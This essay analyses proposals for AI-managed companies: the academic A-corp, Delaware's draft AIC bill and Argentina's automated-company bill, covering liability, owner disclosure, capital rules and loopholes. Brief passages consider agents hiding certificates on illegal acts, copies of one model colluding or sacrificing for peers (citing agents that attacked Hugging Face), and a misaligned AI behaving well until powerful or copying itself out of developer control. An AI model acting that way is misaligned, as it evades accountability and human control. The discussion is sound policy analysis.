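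## What would a new kind of company for AI agents change?

An agent that acted through its own registered company would be easier to insure, and to sue, than one whose user nobody knows. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a shop in San Francisco whose manager, Luna, is an AI agent. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff, but in law it is only a tool of the business that uses it.

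Three proposals would create a type of company that an AI agent openly manages. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, in *How to Count AIs*. Delaware officials have drafted a bill for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", or AIC. Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill for "automated companies". In all three, a victim could claim against the company's assets. The proposals differ in how easily the victim could find the humans behind the company and how much those humans could lose.

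### How an A-corp would work

An A-corp would have human owners, and its founders would have to disclose who those owners are. A later change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record, as with land. This is stricter than the Corporate Transparency Act, which let a company report a sale afterwards. But a secret buyer could still have a nominee recorded as the owner.

The A-corp's other main feature is a digital key. The AI that manages the company holds a master key, and every contract, loan or payment must carry a certificate made with that key. Without the certificate, the act doesn't legally count as the company's. The manager can also issue weaker "tokens" to other agents. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the slow internet connection, one copy of Claude might get a token to inspect the network's settings but not change them, and another a token to spend up to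 $100. A public registry would hold the matching public keys and could list each agent's limits. A supplier could then check in a fraction of a second whether an agent may commit its company to a $10,000 order.

Any act that carries an A-corp's certificate would count as the A-corp's own, whichever copy performed it. The A-corp could not avoid liability by showing that a copy acted outside its job, as employers sometimes can with employees. Courts would not have to tell the copies apart, but an agent about to do something illegal would have a good reason to leave the certificate off.

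Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary use would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with the AI, some agents will lie about which company they belong to, and some businesses would rather not ask. They would eventually require agents to act through A-corps for any economically significant public activity, and require businesses to check. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm. These duties would work well for sales and loans, where both sides identify themselves, but would do little about break-ins, where the intruder doesn't.

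### The A-corp's owners

An A-corp's owners would have limited liability by default. Arbel and colleagues argue that this would encourage people to use A-corps, and that further liability would not deter harm that owners could not have prevented. They expect existing law to deal with owners who could have prevented it. A court can pierce the corporate veil if the company had too little capital or was a cover for fraud, and an owner who orders an agent to do wrong is personally liable. If existing law proves too weak, they are willing to make piercing easier or even abolish limited liability for A-corps.

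The argument about deterrence overlooks that every owner can choose whether to run the agent at all. The van business split into ten companies was worth running only because other people bore most of the harm it caused. An owner who cannot supervise an agent can still switch it off, but has less reason to if the A-corp holds only $10,000.

The proposal also sets no minimum capital. Arbel and colleagues expect customers and lenders in large transactions to avoid A-corps that could not pay for a mistake. A pedestrian like Walkovszky cannot avoid a company in this way, and in New York, at least, the court would not make Carlton pay him just because the company had little capital.

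An owner could split a business among several A-corps to keep the risky work away from the money. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each one would discourage this, and they point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. But an owner needs only enough A-corps to make that separation, and Carlton needed only ten companies. Disclosure would help a victim find the sister companies, but the victim would still need a court willing to treat them as one business.

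A-corps could also give tokens to one another, so a rich A-corp might hire a poor one to do its dangerous jobs, much as Shell planned to use contractors for its crude oil.

### Would agents sort themselves into stable actors?

Arbel and colleagues' most original claim is that A-corps would supply thick identity without anyone having to work out each agent's goals. An agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal, including money, permissions and above all computing power, without which it cannot run. If A-corps are the main legal way for agents to hold these resources, the agent with the master key will be careful about who gets access to them.

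In one example, an instance of Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and holds an A-corp's master key. Another instance has to book a flight to Copenhagen and asks for access. The first might let the second research cars to the airport, and extend its permissions if it proves trustworthy. The second might accept because it has no money of its own and some of its goals are compatible with the Istanbul trip. An exact copy with the same goal would be a safer partner, so the first instance could give it much broader powers.

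Some managers will trust the wrong agents, and their A-corps will waste money on internal fights, run out of computing power and stop operating. The A-corps that last should be those whose agents work towards the same goals. A court could fine such a company and expect the agents in charge to respond, without knowing how many there were. Anna and Betty, the imaginary twins, would in effect choose whether to count as one actor or two by choosing whether to share a bank account.

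The mechanism is plausible within one A-corp but much weaker between A-corps. Arbel and colleagues write that their scheme can govern agents whether or not the agents care about their copies, as long as the copies belong to the same A-corp. But thousands of people might each own an A-corp, all managed by copies of the same model. If those AI managers share a goal, one of them may accept a fine so that the others can succeed, much as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face made sacrifices for their peers.

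The mechanism also works only if the agent loses something when the company pays a fine. In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that a human owner whose aims differ from the agent's might take all the profits as dividends and close the company. They suggest that a sensible owner would leave the agent some money to spend on its own goals, as a kind of salary. If Luna's owner took all the profit and paid the computing bill separately, a fine would cost the owner money and change little for Luna. The penalty would then work through the owner, which requires only thin identity.

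An A-corp whose agents all agree may still behave badly. Suppose one has $20,000 and its manager considers a job that pays $5,000 but has a 10% chance of doing $1 million of damage to strangers. The expected damage is $100,000. But the company can lose only the $25,000 it would have after being paid, so its expected loss is $2,500 and the job looks profitable. Competition will not remove companies like this quickly, because nine out of ten such jobs make them money.

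Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and watch language models adjust their behaviour. The simulation supports their view that agents respond to incentives. It does not test whether agents with a shared budget and different instructions would sort themselves into stable groups, though that would be fairly easy to try.

### Objections to the A-corp

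One objection is that fines work on people because people feel fear and loss, and software feels neither. Arbel and colleagues give the same answer they gave Balkin, that the agent only has to adjust its plans in response. The agent would also have to understand the penalty and believe that a court will impose it.

A more serious worry is that an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues answer that a misaligned agent would want resources anyway, and that authorities can see and confiscate what an A-corp holds. They also argue that an agent with a legal way to pursue its goals would have less reason to rebel, and that if it rebelled anyway, other A-corps that profit from an orderly economy would have reason to help stop it. A model that copied itself out of its developer's control, they add, would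 be only a stored file until someone sold it computing power, and sellers would prefer customers with an A-corp.

Visible assets would help if the authorities acted early enough. The hope that other A-corps would intervene is less convincing, because many of them might run on the same model that had gone wrong.

Others fear that successful A-corps would slowly take over the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go to somebody, and without A-corps they may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and share the money with people who had lost their jobs. But they could do the same with ordinary companies that use AI, so this supports the tax more than it supports A-corps.

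Arbel and colleagues also say they will address criminals who switch identities and agents that cause a single enormous harm, but their replies to objections cover neither. Both are hard cases for the A-corp, because a criminal can abandon an A-corp that holds no assets, and one that has already caused a catastrophe has no future income that a court could threaten to take.

### What Delaware has drafted

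Delaware's proposal is more modest, and it exists as a draft bill. A state committee that studies AI proposed it in June 2026 as the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced it in the General Assembly. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, expects that to happen in 2027.

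Under the draft, an AI agent would manage the AIC's business, and the company would have exactly one owner, called its member. AICs could operate only in a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials can waive some of the usual rules. The trial would last 30 months, and each company would have up to 24 months to complete its test. Applicants would need approval from a committee that includes the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court. They could ask for exemption from any state regulation if the agency in charge of it agreed, but not from criminal or consumer-protection law. They would also have to swear that they could switch the agent off.

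An AIC could deal only with other organisations during the trial, because the draft's definition of "counterparty" excludes individuals. Before each dealing, the AIC would have to give the counterparty the name and contact details of the AIC's member, a registration number, the test's end date and the address for complaints. It would also have to explain that the law limits the member's liability and that Delaware does not endorse the test.

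The AI manager must document every action in a "signed record". Under the draft, signing includes attaching any electronic symbol, sound or process to a record with the intention of authenticating it. A cryptographic signature would qualify, but a typed name might too. These records stay inside the company, where the member and the officials can see them, whereas an A-corp's certificate goes to the other party at the time of the transaction.

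The table sets both designs beside the ordinary LLC that an owner could use today.

| | Delaware LLC | Draft AIC | A-corp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may own it | Almost anyone, including other companies | One member, which during the trial must be a Delaware company, partnership or trust | Humans whose identity is known |
| Owner on the public record | No | The member's name only | Yes |
| Record of what the agent does | None required | Signed record kept by the company | Certificate that outsiders can check |
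| Minimum capital | None | An amount that the secretary of state chooses | None proposed |
| Owner's liability | Limited | Limited, with more protection if the AIC has enough capital | Limited by default |
| Yearly state tax | $400 | $1,000 | Not specified |

Some legal claims, such as fraud, usually require the victim to prove what the wrongdoer knew and intended. Courts have more trouble establishing this for software than for people, because nobody can read knowledge or intent from a model's weights. One clause in the draft solves this problem by presuming that the AI agent and its company know everything the agent has stored or could work out from its training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen. The company would have to prove otherwise.

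### Whose name goes on the certificate?

The public certificate that creates an AIC must give the AIC's name, purpose, registered agent and member, and it may contain nothing else. During the trial, the member would always be a company, partnership or trust, because only an "entity" can apply and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. The certificate therefore could not name the member's human owners, even if the founder wanted to include them.

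Suppose Priya owns Priya Ventures LLC, which becomes the member of an AIC. A victim who looks up the AIC will find Priya Ventures. Delaware keeps no record of who owns that LLC, and FinCEN no longer asks for this information. The registered agent must have the name and contact details of a human "member representative", but this can be an employee or somebody Priya has hired. If Priya sells Priya Ventures to a stranger, the AIC still has the same member, so its certificate remains accurate without an update.

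The officials who run the trial may know more. On the application form, they must request the applicant's details and any criminal convictions of its "key personnel". The committee may add a question about owners but is not required to. The records are exempt from Delaware's public records law, though officials may share them with other agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries. A private victim is not on that list and would probably have to sue to learn who owned Priya Ventures.

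### One AIC behind another

Under the draft, an AIC may not be the member of another AIC, presumably to prevent chains of AI-run companies with no human nearby. But putting an ordinary company between two AICs seems to get around this rule. For example, Priya's first AIC could form Middle LLC for $110, and Middle LLC could become the member of a second AIC.

| Company | Actual owner | Owner on Delaware's public record |
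|---|---|---|
| First AIC | Priya Ventures LLC | Priya Ventures LLC |
| Middle LLC | First AIC | Nobody |
| Second AIC | Middle LLC | Middle LLC |

Middle LLC is a Delaware limited liability company, which the draft expressly allows as a member. In this arrangement, no AIC is a member of another AIC. The ban on such membership also lacks the words "directly or indirectly", which appear in the clause that protects members from liability. A judge could conclude that the drafters knew how to cover indirect links and chose not to.

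If Priya went further and gave Middle LLC to the second AIC, the two companies would own each other, like John's companies and Bayern's pair of LLCs. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, but the second AIC would still have Middle LLC as its member, even though no human would own either company.

During the trial, officials could stop such schemes. Middle LLC would have to apply separately, prove it had enough capital and name a human contact, and the committee could refuse it for any reason. The first AIC would also need a stated purpose broad enough to include owning companies. A court might also look through Middle LLC, because the draft keeps the general principles of equity in force.

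These safeguards mostly depend on the committee, which would disappear if AICs became a permanent option. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to move AICs into ordinary law if the trial goes well, according to Spotlight Delaware. Without the committee, adding "directly or indirectly" to the ban would help only if someone also had to report who owned Middle LLC.

### What could an injured stranger claim?

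Suppose an AIC runs delivery robots for restaurants, and a robot hits a pedestrian. The AIC gave its disclosures to the restaurants but not to the pedestrian. Applicants must describe the risks that outsiders face, but the draft tells officials to check only that the plan protects counterparties. If the robot carried no label, the pedestrian would first have to find out which company ran it.

The main protection is a capital requirement. An AIC counts as "adequately capitalized" if it can pay its debts as they fall due, has enough capital for its kind of business, and keeps a minimum amount of cash. Its assets must also exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than that minimum. The draft lets the secretary of state set the minimum. If an AIC falls short, its member loses a defence, and a victim can argue that the AIC was merely the member's agent or instrument. This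 moves towards Judge Keating's dissent in the taxi case, because thin capital would count against the owner.

The draft also requires the member to put in more money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Suppose the minimum is $50,000, the AIC has $120,000 in cash and no debts, and a court awards the pedestrian $800,000. The AIC now needs assets of more than $850,000, so its member owes it just over $730,000. Read literally, this duty would give the AIC enough money to pay the pedestrian in full. But another clause provides that the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so a court would have to decide which clause prevails.

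| | Member has $5 million | Member has $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Liability shield prevails | Pedestrian gets $120,000 | Pedestrian gets $120,000 |
| Duty to add capital prevails | Pedestrian gets $800,000 | Pedestrian gets $130,000 |

The draft's supporters describe its liability shield differently. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was its main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC, like any LLC, exists so that owners are not automatically liable for its debts. John Nay, the head of the AI company Norm Ai, and Patibanda-Sanchez say in the official case for the AIC, *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026), that the shield does not apply when a member fails to capitalize the company. The drafters could clarify when the shield applies with one sentence, and should do so before anybody gets hurt.

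Even the generous reading helps little if the member has almost no money. An applicant must prove that it has enough capital when it applies, but after that only the AIC has to keep enough. Priya Ventures could show $5 million in January and pay most of it to Priya in February, and the pedestrian would have to rely on fraudulent transfer law to get it back. The draft does not require insurance, which would pay the pedestrian even if the member had no money left. Delaware's $1,000 tax would also come ahead of the pedestrian's claim if the AIC became insolvent.

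The member remains liable for its own misconduct, for using the AIC to commit fraud, and for letting it do business that the member should have known was outside its stated purpose. It is also liable for using the AIC in a wilful violation of law, which the draft defines to include conduct the violator should have known was illegal. The pedestrian could therefore recover more if Priya Ventures had ignored reports of robots running red lights. If nobody foresaw the accident, the pedestrian could look only to the AIC's money and the disputed duty to add capital.

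### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026. President Javier Milei defended it in the *Financial Times*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it days later. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a post by Arbel and colleagues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes the bill and adds to the debate.

Under the bill, an automated company would be run entirely by AI agents. Article 14 would require it to say in its charter that it is automated and to include "Automatizada" in its name. The company would be liable with its assets for any harm its agents did. Arbel and colleagues approve of this liability rule, but they object that the bill would label automated companies without controlling them, since it provides no registry of agents, no digital keys and no disclosure of beneficial owners.

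A supplier could learn from the label that software ran the company it was about to deal with, but the pedestrian could not learn from it whose robot was on the pavement. Unless Argentina's other laws filled the gap, the pedestrian might identify the company and still not know who was taking its profits. Delaware's draft would require more on every point, including a named member, a registered agent and some capital.

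Harari warns that making AI-run companies legal persons would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration, disclosure and credentials that the state can cancel would keep them under control. This reply supports the A-corp but not the Argentine bill, which they say lacks all three safeguards.

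Harari's warning is about power, so better records would address only part of it. A company with disclosed owners can still lobby, buy up competitors or hold a great deal of property. The law already allows ordinary companies to do those things, and an AI can already manage one on its owner's behalf. A new type of company would add official approval, and perhaps scale.

### Does a new legal person help victims?

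Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous commerce is already possible and that a ban would fail. If the United States gives it no legal way to operate, they expect it to move offshore or onto anonymous networks where no court can reach it. An AIC would have a name, a record of its actions and some money for victims to claim. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee, told its June meeting that agents already make transactions and that nobody is clearly accountable when they go wrong.

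Critics think the draft gives owners too much in return. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield looked too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents on safety assessments and industry's role. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI projects. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

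Both sides have a point, because they compare the AIC with different alternatives. If Kestrel Supplies runs its 1,000 purchasing agents itself, a supplier they harm can claim against everything Kestrel owns. If Kestrel puts them in an AIC, the supplier may get only what the AIC owns. But if Kestrel follows Crawford's advice and gives each agent its own LLC, the supplier may get almost nothing, and an AIC with real capital would be an improvement.

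A legal person would help victims most when the swindler is anonymous, but an anonymous swindler would not form an AIC, because the application goes to the attorney general. Anyone who only wants to hide or protect assets can buy a Delaware LLC, which costs less each year and requires no capital or approval. The AIC would therefore mainly attract firms that victims could already find.

Those firms might want an AIC for its exemptions from regulation, or because it clearly protects the owner against claims that the agent was acting for them. An LLC's owner cannot be sure of that protection today when software runs the business. The new protection needs justification more than any other part of the draft, and the general case for giving agents a legal identity does not justify it. Supporters could argue that the extra capital and records are a fair exchange, but they would have to show that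 the minimum capital was high enough for the work. Spotlight Delaware asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could take over a risky business such as a small nuclear plant. He conceded that it could but did not believe a company would do it.

Some supporters also stand to gain. Company taxes and fees bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new type of company would be a huge benefit to the state's income. Norm Ai leads the partnership developing the framework. These interests don't make the idea wrong, but they are a reason to open the committee's records. A trial could teach lawmakers a lot about how often AI-run companies harm people and whether the companies' capital covers the harm. The draft would require the committee to publish a final report, but outsiders would see few of the records behind it.

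### State laws against AI personhood

Some American states have instead passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah passed a similar law in 2024.

These laws may not stop any of the three proposals. In each, the company is the legal person, and the AI agent is its manager and has no rights of its own. Delaware's draft comes closest to treating an AI agent as a legal person, because its definition of "person" includes an AI agent when the word refers to an AIC's manager. Even so, a Utah court could let a victim sue a Delaware AIC without treating its software as a person.

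A ban on AI managers would be more direct. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would forbid AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. Ohio could apply such a rule to companies formed there, but Delaware law would normally govern the management of a Delaware AIC.
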